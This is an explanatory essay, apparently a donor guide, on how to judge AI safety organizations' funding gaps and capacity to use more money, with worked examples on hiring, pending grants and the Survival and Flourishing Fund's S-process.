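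The technical safety team's growth also suggests that staff time was the bottleneck. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025) reports that the team had tripled in a year and its grants had roughly tripled too, with no apparent fall in quality. Its three investigators were on course to give more than $140 million in 2025, or about $47 million each. But the extra staff don't fully explain the increase in grants, because progress in AI had also made more safety experiments worth funding.

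All three men were encouraging people to become grantmakers, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. The shortage is also partly Coefficient Giving's choice. In spring 2026 it advertised for at least ten grantmakers and generalists and called itself "acutely capacity-constrained." More than 1,500 people applied, according to a reply from Coefficient Giving that a rejected applicant later posted. Muehlhauser explained that Coefficient Giving would rather leave a position empty than hire someone below its standard, partly because managers' time is scarce too. Hazell thought it had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

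Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants through Manifund, doubted that the field needed many more grantmakers. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 made grants, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. If a typical organization has ten people, each grantmaker has fewer than three organizations to look after. One of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers replied that this estimate leaves out people who would join the field if someone funded them, and that finding them takes a lot of time. In an example Mendel gives, a researcher asked him for $10,000 of computing power, and after several conversations Mendel gave him and a colleague $1 million for a more ambitious project. The two later founded Theorem, a company that develops ways to prove software correct.

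Aaron Scher, another commenter, thought the field had plenty of money but too few strong applicants. If so, adding grantmakers helps only if they are good at creating new groups, and he had seen too little evidence that they are. Theorem is one success, but the person who funded it chose it as the example, so it doesn't settle whether grantmakers are generally good at this.

Established groups compete with new ones for funders' staff time. Coefficient Giving closed a call for proposals to give its staff more time to find founders. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a choice between expanding existing grantees and creating new ones, since both require "scarce grantmaker time." A good group may therefore wait months because its funder is busy starting another one. The wait can also end suddenly. In the letter, Coefficient Giving warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically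 in 2026, but by August it was rising very fast.

### Can part-timers do the work?

Alexander's strongest objection concerned the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which takes on temporary evaluators, sometimes including him. The evaluators spend a month or two on applications and then move millions of dollars to groups much like the five he named, because the groups seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

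Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient Giving was happy to support many of the fund's grantees, and that these groups probably still had gaps for the reasons he had listed. He knew something discouraging about a few grantees and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same choice. He also expected his new colleagues to spend most of their time on strategy and new organizations, which take far longer than judging applications.

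This only partly answers Alexander. Starting an organization may well need full-time staff, but giving more to MATS doesn't, and Coefficient Giving could in principle hire part-timers to handle simple renewals. Manifund already gives budgets to part-time grantmakers, and 13 of them gave away $2 million in 2025. In 2023, such grants provided $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. However, Manifund was raising money when it told this story, and one early success isn't evidence of how the average grant turned out.

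Part-timers do have trouble judging whether a group needs the money. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), one of the fund's evaluators complained that he and his colleagues paid too little attention to applicants' runways and to what other funders would do. The fund had told them to expect 30 hours of work, but he needed much more. The fund's operator replied that they had to form opinions on only 50 of the roughly 200 proposals, but 30 hours would still have allowed only 36 minutes for each. Nobody was responsible for following a group from one year to the next. A grant from the fund is therefore better evidence that a group does good work than that it has a funding gap.

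### Waiting for an answer

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round shows how hard it is for a group to predict its income. Before applications closed on April 22, the fund had published estimates for the round's three tracks totaling $14 million to $28 million. On September 30 it announced its recommendations, which came to $63.1 million across 115 grants after small revisions.

Part of the difference came from a new funder, Dustin Moskovitz, who paid for $29 million. The estimate had named only Jaan Tallinn, whose $34.1 million alone exceeded the top of the range. Most of the excess was in a track for work on freedom and the concentration of power, where the evaluators recommended $31.2 million instead of the expected $2 million to $4 million.

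The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tended to underestimate how much it will grant. According to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, none of its ten general rounds from late 2019 to 2024 came in below the estimate, and most exceeded it. A group could reasonably have expected a large total in 2026, but could have inferred little from that about its own grant. With about 200 proposals, the midpoint of the fund's estimate came to $105,000 per proposal, and the final total came to $316,000 per proposal. Few applicants received close to that average, and roughly four in ten got nothing.

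A recommended grant can still be delayed or withdrawn before the charity is paid. Charities usually receive the money within about 20 business days, but checks can add one to three months, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026). A group that applied in April might be paid as late as January. The fund withdrew one recommendation in October because of the recipient's public statements.

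The fund makes smaller, faster "speculation grants" to shorten the wait, and it approved more than $8 million of these in April and May. They appear to count toward the later recommendation. In the withdrawn case, the recipient had already received a speculation grant, and the funders withheld only the remainder. A donor who adds the speculation grant to the later recommendation would overestimate the group's income and underestimate its gap.

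Other funders were also late this autumn. Lightcone Commons expected to have recommendations around October 23. By November 1 it had published no results, though one recipient, Manifold Markets, had already announced a $275,000 grant from it. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that supports academic research, had not announced grants it was due to decide in the summer. A group asking for money this December may know about an unannounced grant, or may be as uncertain as donors are.

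### Working out the gap with a grant pending

The invented group has $1.9 million in cash and committed income for next year, and useful plans that cost $2.6 million. Suppose it is also waiting to hear whether a foundation will renew a $1 million grant, and estimates a 70% chance of renewal.

| | Money available | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation refuses (30%) | $1.9M | $700,000 |
| The foundation renews (70%) | $2.9M | none, with $300,000 left over |
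| Counting 70% of the grant as income | $2.6M | none |
| Average of the two possible gaps | | $210,000 |

Counting 70% of the grant as income makes the gap vanish. But the group will never have that $700,000. It will have either $300,000 too much or $700,000 too little, and the surplus in one case can't pay salaries in the other. The better method is to work out the gap for each outcome and then weight it by its probability:

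70% × $0 + 30% × $700,000 = $210,000

The simpler method gives the right average only when the pending grant is no larger than the gap that would exist without it, as with the $600,000 application in the first section.

A donor who gives $700,000 today has a 30% chance of filling a gap of that size and a 70% chance of adding to a surplus. Her gift may also lead the foundation to renew its grant for less.

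The 70% is a guess, and the average gap would be $70,000 at 90% and $350,000 at 50%. The donor can ask how the group's last few applications to the same foundation turned out, how much it requested each time, and how late the answers came.

Late payment can create a gap even when the renewal is certain. If neither the renewal nor the firm income arrives until June, the group's $800,000 in cash will run out in late April. It will need another $283,000 to get through May, even though it will end the year with $300,000 to spare. A loan would solve the problem, or a regular donor could give in April what she usually gives in December.

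## Can the organization turn more money into more work?

Most AI safety groups spend mainly on staff, so their ability to use more money depends largely on how fast they can hire well. A group can borrow to cover a month's cash shortage, but finding and training new staff can take a year or more even when the money is already in the bank.

### What slows growth

The first difficulty is finding experienced candidates, because most of the many people who want to work on AI safety are beginners. Kairos (2026), a group that runs training programs for the field, received 6,000 applications for its research program SPAR in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500. Many of the additional applications were weak, and the number of strong ones grew more slowly than the total.

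Growing groups often lack mentors for beginners. Resolution, the new alignment organization, says a shortage of experienced researchers is one of the bottlenecks to spending money in the field, and it doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. Kairos thinks the biggest gap is now in generalists, people who can run programs and start projects. The two claims are compatible. A group may have hundreds of applicants for a junior post but only two for research director.

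Hiring also takes time. Suppose a group advertises a job in January and runs written tests and interviews until the end of March. The person it chooses has to give two or three months' notice and may need a visa, so she starts in June or July. A December donation to fund her job therefore pays for about half a year of her work in the following year.

Once a new hire arrives, someone has to train and supervise her. If a manager can supervise six people, a group that adds 18 needs three more managers, and it will usually promote its best researchers, who then do less research. Resolution hopes to limit this problem by giving a few research directors wide authority over hiring and direction in their own areas. That should reduce the need for coordination, but it makes growth depend on finding the directors.

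Office and legal work tends to increase in steps. An organization may need only another desk for its twentieth employee but have to rent another floor for its twenty-first. Hiring in a new country can require a payroll provider and legal advice before anyone there starts work. Kairos began forming a proper operations team as it grew to 12 people, after running with very few for most of its history.

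Finally, quality can fall as an organization grows. A group under pressure to reach a target may hire people it would have rejected a year earlier, and decisions slow down as more people have to agree. Funders worry about this in their own growth too. Coefficient Giving, for example, wants to grow a lot without becoming too bureaucratic to make big decisions quickly.

### A model of one year's growth

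A donor can turn a hiring plan into a rough spending figure:

extra useful spending in a year = hires × full cost of each × part of the year worked + extra computing power and contracts

The full cost of an employee includes salary, benefits, taxes, equipment and a share of the rent. For example, a group of 20 people that spends $5 million a year spends $250,000 per person. If it plans to have 40 people by the end of next year and to spend another $1 million on computing power and outside contractors, it would have to ask for $6 million to cover a full year of the expansion.

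The group can't spend that much in the first year, because the new hires won't all start on January 1. If they join evenly through the year, the average new hire works for six months that year. The last column of the table shows what happens if the group finds only half the people and so needs only half the computing power and contracts.

| | Full-year cost | Doubles on schedule | Makes half the hires |
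|---|---|---|---|
| Hires | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Average part of the year worked | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cost of new staff | $5.0M | $2.5M | $1.25M |
| Computing power and contracts | $1.0M | $1.0M | $0.5M |
| Extra useful spending | $6.0M | $3.5M | $1.75M |

A group that raised the whole $6 million would have $2.5 million left at the end of the year if everything went to plan, and $4.25 million left if it made half the hires. The last column may still overstate spending, since a group that struggles to find people usually also hires them late. If the ten newcomers worked an average of four months, the extra spending would be $1.33 million.

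The group will need the leftover money in the second year, when all 20 new hires draw a full year's pay. Until then, it only adds to the group's reserves.

The model measures spending, and work grows more slowly. Suppose newcomers are half as productive as their colleagues for their first six months, and that each takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time during those months. When hires join evenly through the year, the average newcomer spends four and a half of her six months in this training period. The 20 newcomers then do the equivalent of 6.25 years of normal work, and training them costs their colleagues 1.5 years:

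6.25 − 1.5 = 4.75 years of extra work

The group has raised its staff spending by 50% and its output by 24%. Each extra year of work has cost about $526,000, more than twice the usual amount. Most of that extra cost disappears in the second year if the new hires stay. A donor who judges an expansion after 12 months will therefore tend to think it is going badly even when it is on track. A group that has to lay people off after a year will have paid for their training and received little of the benefit.

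### What a donor can check

Most of the evidence about hiring is in records that a well-run group already keeps.

| What to ask for | Money is probably the bottleneck if | Something else probably is if |
|---|---|---|
| Open roles, and how long the last few took to fill | Roles filled within a few months, with good candidates left over | The same role has been open for most of a year |
| Offers the group couldn't make for lack of money | Several people passed the final stage and got no offer | Nobody else passed |
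| Staff per manager | Someone is ready to lead the new team | One founder already supervises 15 people |
| Past budgets against actual spending | The group hired and spent about as planned | Much of last year's hiring budget is still in the bank |

None of these is conclusive on its own. Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that it was hiring aggressively, yet Manifund found no open roles on its careers page in mid-October. Coefficient Giving may have just filled its vacancies, or it may prefer to approach people privately. An organization can also have unspent money without having trouble spending it. Epoch AI (2026), which publishes data on the progress of AI, raised $10.3 million in 2025 and spent $5 million, but its spending had risen 70% in a year, and a group that receives a large grant in April would not normally spend it all by December.

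The best evidence that an organization can turn more money into more work is a particular candidate it could not hire for lack of money. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) comes close to providing this. Forethought, which studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, was choosing new researchers at the time. It expected to hire at least three, but thought a shortage of money might force it to hire or support fewer than it considered best.

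The claim is cautious, but a donor could check it. Forethought's basic budget for 2026 was $4.1 million for the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff, and its larger budget was $5.1 million for 16.02. Each additional person would cost about $324,000, close to the basic budget's average of $317,000. So the larger budget wasn't padded with spending unrelated to staff, at least relative to the basic one.

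The donor would also want to know how many good candidates the hiring round produced. If six were good enough and Forethought could afford three, lack of money was limiting its hiring. If only three were good enough, a larger donation would have gone to its reserves or its programs for outside researchers. Forethought could have answered this within a few months, so an unsure donor could have promised the money on condition that a fourth strong candidate appeared.

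### The 2026 expansion

Much larger grants are now testing the absorptive capacity of AI safety groups. Coefficient Giving has been encouraging the groups it thinks strongest to propose bigger plans, and says it made most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks in 2026. It also says that not every organization or idea should grow.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million of basic funding and $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The decision came six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution began with researchers from Timaeus and a British government team, and it wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

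Redwood Research, a lab known for studying how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is receiving a grant of more than $70 million over two years, an average of more than $35 million a year. According to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, it spent $2.92 million in 2024, so the average yearly funding from the grant is about 12 times what it spent that year.

Epoch AI is receiving $68 million over three years and plans to roughly triple its capacity. In January it was trying to raise $3 million and said it could productively use another $10 million. The grant comes to almost $23 million a year, well above that $13 million total. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a first $22.7 million in October. Either Epoch AI underestimated how much it could use, or some of the money will take longer to produce results than the budget implies. If tripling capacity means going from the 21 full-time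 staff of 2025 to about 63, the grant provides $360,000 per person each year, compared with the $238,000 per person Epoch AI spent in 2025. Higher pay and more computing power could explain the difference.

| Group | Size before | New money | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | New in 2026 | $108M, plus up to $52M | 40 to 80 staff in two years |
| Redwood Research | Spent $2.9M in 2024 | Over $70M for two years | Expand its research |
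| Epoch AI | Spent $5M in 2025, 21 full-time staff | $68M for three years | Roughly triple capacity |
| Kairos | 3 staff in January 2026 | $50M for two years | 18 staff by the end of 2026 |
| FAR.AI | 15 researchers in January 2026 | Over $30M committed in 2025 | More than 30 researchers within a year |

Kairos has the clearest early result. It grew from three people to 12 within the year. Its program for student groups had already grown from supporting 15 organizers a semester to more than 100 while the staff was still tiny. Kairos has also traced about 80 people who took full-time jobs at AI safety organizations after its programs, though some would have taken such jobs anyway.

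*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* sets a target of 15 or more new researchers by January 2027, so a donor considering FAR.AI this December can ask how many have started. The large grants to Redwood, Resolution and Epoch AI are only months old. The first real evidence of whether these organizations can turn the money into more work will be how many people join in 2027 and what those people produce.

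BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, has grown differently, by taking on grantmaking. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact* records a two-year, $2.5 million grant from Coefficient Giving in 2024. In September 2026 BlueDot took over Coefficient Giving's grants for people changing careers, and Manifund expects it to give away $11 million this year with about one person's time. An organization can handle much more money this way without hiring many people. But the useful work depends on the recipients, so BlueDot's total is little evidence of whether its courses could grow at the same rate.

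So far these groups have mostly shown that they can make large plans. They also compete for the same people, and Resolution acknowledges that its recruiting may add to the shortage of experienced researchers. If the field has about 1,400 workers, as Marcus Abramovitch estimated, Resolution's target alone equals 3% to 6% of them. If eight of a group's 20 new hires come from other safety groups, the group grows by 20 but the field gains at most 12 people. The donor should subtract the work those eight would have done in their previous jobs.

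Economists who study foreign aid have long described a similar limit. A country can receive the money for a hundred clinics in a year, but it can't train the nurses and administrators in that time, so aid agencies hire existing staff away from the government and from each other, and wages rise. Economists usually expect returns to fall as aid grows relative to the economy. They disagree about how quickly, partly because donors often send more aid to countries already in difficulty. The comparison with AI safety is imperfect, since safety groups can recruit from a huge technology industry and a poor country can't easily import nurses. But it suggests that a donor should look at the whole field's supply of people as well as one group's plan.

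### Redwood has grown before

Redwood's new grant is easier to judge because the lab has already expanded once. Redwood Research had ten staff in October 2021 and wanted to grow into a lab that did lots of alignment work. Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, a summary of the lab's tax return, lists 38 employees and $12.8 million of expenses for 2022. By 2024 its expenses had fallen 77%, to the $2.92 million mentioned above, and its revenue that year was $22,100.

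Not all of that drop was in research, because in 2022 Redwood also ran Constellation, a large shared office for AI safety groups that now operates separately. Redwood had also been counting on $6.6 million from FTX's charitable arm, but FTX collapsed before paying it. But Redwood's leaders openly admit that much of the early research disappointed them.

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, and Ryan Greenblatt, its chief scientist, describe a first project that tried to train a classifier, a program that sorts text, to catch every passage describing an injury. About six people worked on it at first. That number grew over six months and later fell to four. Shlegeris thinks the project went "kind of surprisingly badly" and had little influence. He wishes Redwood had assumed that its first paper would be poor and started with something that took a month.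 Redwood then assigned many people to study how AI models work internally, and he now thinks it should have skipped that work.

Growth also put Redwood in competition with Anthropic for recruits, and Shlegeris says Redwood felt it had to project strength. The first published account of the classifier made the results sound better than they were, and Redwood later apologized. A donor who read that account when it came out would have been misled about whether the funding was producing results.

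Redwood became known for a later project on controlling AI systems that may be plotting against their users. That project took an average of two or three people about four months. Greenblatt thinks many projects are slow because too many people work on them and wait for each other, although he accepts that a small team may be less efficient on a big project.

This is good evidence that Redwood was limited in 2022 by the lack of a research direction that justified its staff, not by a lack of money. Still, Greenblatt himself first came to Redwood to help teach a training course it ran during the expansion. If the lab had stayed at ten people and run no course, it might never have hired him, and he went on to lead its best-known work. That one hire may have made the expansion worth its cost, but a donor could not have foreseen it from the budget.

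Redwood is in a better position now because its leaders have learned from the first attempt and have a research program that others want to build on. But $35 million a year is nearly three times what it spent at its previous peak, and its recent successes came from small teams. Before adding to the grant, a donor should ask how many separate small teams Redwood can run and who will lead each one.

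### Grow now or grow slowly?

The argument for growing now is that hiring takes time. If much more money arrives in 2027 or 2028, a group that already has managers and a working recruitment process can use it, while one that waited will only be starting to recruit. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) applies the same reasoning to health charities.

People who expect very powerful AI within a few years have more reason to hurry. Kairos used to worry that early-career people would take one to three years to become useful. It now estimates five to nine months, though only for the most promising ones. That makes hiring beginners look better on a short timetable, but Kairos is judging its own programs.

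The argument against this is that the later money may not come. Coefficient Giving acknowledges this in global health, where the future giving it anticipates depends on the price of some very volatile assets, the share that donors give away soon, and the share that goes to the cause. It considers low or zero funding as likely as funding far above its expectations. An AI safety group that expands in the hope of later funding takes a similar risk, and its staff bear much of it. Some people had left other jobs for AI safety because of FTX's promises before the money vanished in 2022.

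The faster the 20-person group grows, the greater the risk. After doubling, it spends $11 million a year. If its income then falls back to $5 million, it loses $500,000 a month, and $5 million of reserves will last ten months. If it had added only five people and a quarter of the computing power and contracts, it would spend $6.5 million a year, lose $125,000 a month and have 40 months to find new funders. Slow growth also has a downside, because the 15 people it didn't hire would have spent that time doing something else.

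Which side is right depends mostly on the group. A group that has turned away excellent candidates and has a manager ready should usually hire those candidates now, before they take other jobs. One that still needs to find its research directors would do better to hire them before other staff. A funder can support both kinds of group without deciding in advance how fast they should grow, by releasing money as each group meets its targets. Resolution's conditional $52 million works roughly this way.

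The expansion also weakens the case for small donors to give to the groups that received the most. A group with several times last year's budget will probably be short of people for a while, and another $20,000 won't help it interview faster. A group of similar quality that the large funders have not yet reached is more likely to have a candidate it could hire with the money.

### Computing power, pay and AI agents

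A group can use some money without hiring anyone. Kairos, for example, has a grant that provides $25 million a year. Even if all 18 of its planned staff earned the top advertised salary of $270,000, their pay would total less than $5 million a year before benefits. Much of the rest can go to student groups, workshops and computing power for trainees. A donor who applied a rule such as $250,000 per employee would badly underestimate what Kairos can spend.

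Research groups can buy computing power almost immediately. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for it in July, separately from the large grant, and Resolution will spend heavily on it. But groups still need people to design experiments and interpret the results. A request for more computing power is convincing if researchers are waiting for machines, but not if part of the group's existing allowance goes unused.

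Higher pay can help a group hire, but each hire may cost more than it first appears. Suppose the 20-person group offers newcomers $50,000 more than it pays its present staff, and this attracts four people who would otherwise have gone to AI companies. Out of fairness, it gives all 20 existing employees the same raise, which costs $1 million a year. The newcomers cost $300,000 each, or $1.2 million together, so the group pays $2.2 million for four extra people, or $550,000 each. That may be a fair price for an excellent research director, but it is too much for four junior researchers unless the raise also stops existing staff from leaving.

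AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, could let an organization turn more money into work without hiring more people. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has been roughly doubling every month, according to an October 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Luke Emberson* page. One researcher can now use up a budget that would once have taken a team to spend. But the analysis measures only use, and OpenAI's researchers don't pay those prices, so it doesn't show that a nonprofit would get its money's worth.

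Tests of finished work have had mixed results. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects, such as design and data analysis, at least as well as a paid professional. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rise from 2.5% when the test came out to 15.8% for the best model in July 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that none of the six models it tried on its own staff's work that month, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for an employee. The second test is closer to what a safety group needs, but models are improving so quickly that its result may soon be out of date.

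An agent doesn't have to replace an employee to be worth paying for. Suppose agents can do half of a researcher's work, and she must do the other half herself, choosing the questions and checking the answers. Even if the agents were instant and free, she could at most double her output. If they could do 80% of her work, she could produce five times as much:

largest possible increase in output = 1 ÷ share of the work she must still do

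Past that point, more spending on agents produces results that nobody has time to check. This is a serious problem in alignment research, where a plausible wrong answer can be dangerous. Resolution plans to use mathematical proofs and experiments to catch agents' mistakes. If the approach works, it would try to raise at least ten times its initial funding, but it isn't confident that automation will work in time.

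AI agents also give donors less reason to hurry. An organization that trains no managers this year can't make up the lost time, but it can buy computing power next year, probably at a lower price for the same level of AI. A donor could reasonably fund the people now and hold back most of the agents' budget until results from a small budget show what the agents can do.

A group can always spend what it receives, so a fully spent budget doesn't show that the money produced more work. Coefficient Giving treats its own spending totals only as a rough sign of how many good opportunities it finds. To judge a $1 million request for computing power and agents, a donor can ask what the last $100,000 bought, which result the group would have missed without it, and who checked that result. For a new team, she can ask what it finished in its first six months, allowing for training. If the group can describe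 only how many people it hired and how much computing power it used, she should wait before funding more of either.

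## How much is the next dollar worth compared with the first?

The next dollar is usually worth less than the first because an organization tends to fund its best ideas before its weaker ones. A marginal value curve shows how much good one more dollar would do at each level of funding, and therefore how quickly that value falls.

Suppose a donor scores the first extra dollar for a safety lab at 10, on a scale of her own, and thinks the score would fall steadily to zero at $1 million. The lab's room for more funding then depends on the lowest score she will accept:

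room for more funding = $1 million × (1 − lowest acceptable score ÷ 10)

If the donor accepts no score below 8, the lab has room for $200,000. If she accepts scores down to 4, it has room for $600,000, and if she accepts scores down to 1, $900,000. As with GiveWell's cut-off, the size of the gap depends on the minimum she sets. A sensible minimum is the score of her best alternative use of the money.

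The curve also shows that the next dollar can be worth less than the average dollar so far. Once the lab has received $600,000, the dollars it has spent have an average score of 7, but the next will score only 4.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses curves like this to recommend grants. It describes its method, the S-process (short for "simulation process"), in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). SFF only publishes the recommendations, and funders such as Jaan Tallinn pay for the grants.

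Evaluators enter a marginal value curve for each application and revise it as they talk to each other. In the 2021 version, an evaluator set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent between those two points. The curve was a straight line unless she changed the bend. She could also score the option of holding money for a later round, which gave her own cut-off for weak applications.

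Each evaluator controls part of the budget. A computer program takes the evaluators in turn and assigns $1,000 of each one's money to the applicant she values most, counting what the others have already assigned. It then moves down her curve for that applicant and goes on to the next evaluator, until the money runs out. The program compares an evaluator's scores only with her own other scores, so she gains nothing by multiplying them all by ten. An applicant can get funding from one enthusiastic evaluator without majority support.

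The funder decides how much money each evaluator controls. Tallinn does this with his own curves, which show how much he values letting each evaluator direct another dollar. In 2025 he could also adjust the final amounts. The three evaluators for the freedom track directed an average of $4.7 million each, while the three for the fairness track directed $0.6 million each, so which evaluators the funder trusts can matter as much as any applicant's curve.

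The fund also averages everyone's curves, weighting each person equally, and treats the result as another evaluator. This average accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million in 2025. FAR.AI got about three-quarters of its $919,000 this way, which suggests broad but moderate support. MIRI got nothing from the average, and 97% of its $1.6 million came from the freedom evaluators. That doesn't prove the others disliked MIRI, because the freedom evaluators may have given it so much that another dollar no longer looked valuable to anyone else.

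### Three applicants and $1.8 million

For example, an evaluator has $1.8 million to divide among a lab, a policy group and a training course, and gives each a straight-line curve.

| Applicant | Score of first dollar | Money is useless beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | 10 | $1.0M |
| Policy group | 8 | $2.0M |
| Training course | 6 | $0.6M |

The lab gets all the money at first, because nothing else scores above 8. Once the lab's score falls to 8, the policy group starts to receive money too. The training course starts to receive money once both scores have fallen to 6.

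| Score of the next dollar | Lab | Policy group | Training course | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10 to 8 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Falls from 8 to 6 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $700,000 |
| Falls from 6 to 4 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 | $900,000 |
| Final grant | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $1,800,000 |

The budget runs out when the next dollar would score 4 at all three groups. At that point she can't improve the result by moving money between them. The policy group gets the largest grant even though the lab's first dollar scores higher, because the policy group's score falls more slowly as its grant grows.

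Multiplying each grant by its average score and adding the results gives 11.2 million points of value. If she had funded the lab until more money had no value there and given the rest to the policy group, the total would have been 10.1 million. Splitting the money equally would also have given about 10.1 million. In this example, ignoring the curves loses about a tenth of the value. GiveWell's 2015 ranking of gaps followed the same logic, but with a few large steps instead of smooth curves.

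### What lay beyond the 2025 budget

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives donors who arrive after the round has closed rare evidence of what the next dollar would have done. The fund reran the process with $5 million and then $15 million added to the budget, and published the extra amounts that were at least $100,000 or at least 10% of a group's basic request.

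| Group | Recommended in 2025 | From the next $5M | From the $10M after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $30,000 | $130,000 |
| FAR.AI | $919,000 | $250,000 | $360,000 |
| METR | $548,000 | $220,000 | $990,000 |
| Forethought | $103,000 | $80,000 | $90,000 |

METR received 1.6% of the actual budget but would have received 4.4% of the next $5 million and almost 10% of the $10 million after that. The estimated value of an additional dollar to METR apparently started lower than for some other groups and fell slowly. MIRI's share fell from 4.7% to about 1%. A donor who gave to the groups with the largest grants because the evaluators seemed to like them best would have chosen badly by the evaluators' own estimates.

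The later columns are less reliable than the first. The fund had to extrapolate how Tallinn would divide the last $10 million among evaluators, and evaluators had little reason to be careful about parts of a curve that no real money would reach. The recommendations also included matching pledges, which the process favored because they would bring in outside money. And the figures don't measure how much a group could spend. MIRI asked donors for $6 million a few months later, but these evaluators would have given it only $160,000 of another $15 million.

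### Requests with several levels

Few donors have a panel of evaluators, but some organizations publish enough detail for a donor to sketch her own curve of how the value of an extra dollar changes as funding grows. MIRI set five targets for its summer 2015 fundraiser, and Nate Soares (2015), its director at the time, described the targets and what each would buy. MIRI then had three researchers, with two more about to start.

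| Target | Extra money | What the extra money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $250,000 | Current work, a 12-month runway and one to three more researchers |
| $500,000 | $250,000 | A team of ten, plus side projects such as hiring specialists in type theory, a branch of mathematics and computer science |
| $1.5M | $1M | A research steward who would spend much of the time recruiting top mathematicians, better pay and growth as fast as MIRI could sustain |
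| $3M | $1.5M | Better equipment, conferences, programming tournaments and a longer runway |
| $6M | $3M | The start of a second research team with a different approach |

The value falls unevenly from one level to the next. The first $250,000 would have brought the team to between six and eight researchers, and the second would have added two to four more. A donor who cared mainly about new researchers might have valued the second amount at least as highly as the first, part of which protected the runway. The value probably dropped after $1.5 million. By MIRI's account, the team would by then be growing as fast as it sustainably could, so the next $1.5 million would have gone to other things. The final $3 million would have paid for what was nearly a new organization, and a donor should have judged it as one, asking who would lead the second team.

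MIRI raised $631,957 from 263 donors. A donor who gave $5,000 because she liked the first target probably didn't pay for it, since the other donors would have passed $500,000 without her. Her money went toward the third target, $1.5 million, and MIRI got only 13% of the way there from $500,000. So she needed to know which part of that level MIRI would fund first. If it was better pay, even a small amount would have helped, but a fraction of the research steward's salary might have bought nothing that year.

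Forethought made two funding requests in its 2025 fundraiser, a basic one for $2.4 million and a full one for $3.9 million. It already had enough to cover its baseline budget until mid-December 2026. The basic request would extend that to June 2027. The full request would fund a larger budget until the same date, including fellowships, events and about three more staff. The $1.5 million difference between the requests matches the difference between the two budgets, which was $1 million for 2026 and would be about $500,000 for half of 2027.

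The smaller request would pay for work that began later, even though it looks like the more urgent one. If donors had given $1 million at the end of 2025, Forethought could have kept its staff as planned and had money for about three months longer, until mid-March 2027. Or it could have expanded right away and still had money until about mid-December 2026.

The choice between funding the existing team for three more months and expanding depends on whether other funders would have paid for early 2027 anyway. Coefficient Giving and Longview were both recommending Forethought to donors they advise, so more money was likely. If the chance of getting it was 90%, the three extra months of funding had only a 10% chance of preventing cuts. If other funders did pay, Forethought could still have used the money to expand, but up to a year later, and some candidates might have taken other jobs by then.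 Expanding therefore looks better at 90%, but at 50% it would have been reasonable to put the existing team first.

### When the first dollars are worth little

Some projects achieve almost nothing until they reach a minimum size, so the value of each additional dollar rises before it falls. Suppose a fourth applicant asks the evaluator in the example for $600,000 to start a research team. The first $300,000 would pay for finding a director and setting up an office, and the evaluator scores it at 1 per dollar. The next $300,000 would pay for research, and she scores it at 12 per dollar.

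This team is worth funding in full. Its $600,000 would produce 3.9 million points, an average of 6.5 per dollar. Taking that money from the other three applicants would reduce their total by 2.8 million points, since their last dollars scored between 4 and about 5.3. Giving the team half would be a mistake, because the first $300,000 would produce 0.3 million points and the others would lose 1.3 million. A program that looked only at the first dollar would never fund the team, because that dollar scores 1, well below the 4 that the other applicants offer.

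When a project needs a minimum sum to go ahead, the right comparison is between the average value per dollar of that sum and the value per dollar of spending it elsewhere. Beyond the minimum, the donor can again consider the value of the next dollar.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 curves could only slope downward, so an evaluator could not draw this shape, but she could enter the average, 6.5, for every dollar up to $600,000. The fund's *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021) deals with the risk that funding stops halfway by asking for the smallest grant an applicant wants the funders to consider. If the process assigns less than that, the money goes to other applicants.

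This gives applicants a reason not to exaggerate the minimum they need. The training course in the example was due to get $200,000. If it had claimed to need at least $250,000, it would have received nothing, and the lab and the policy group would have shared the money. Forms can't help a small donor in the same way. If MIRI had been just short of $3 million in 2015, an ordinary gift would not have started the second team. A small donor could have pledged money on condition that others pledged the rest, or given to a group that could use a small sum.

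### Rating need separately from quality

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has been an evaluator for the fund three times, gives each nonprofit he recommends two ratings. The first is for funding needed, which is low if less than about $250,000 could fill the group's gap, medium if the figure is between $250,000 and $2 million, and high if the group could probably make good use of more. The second is his confidence that the group is a good choice, which depends partly on how much time he had to investigate.

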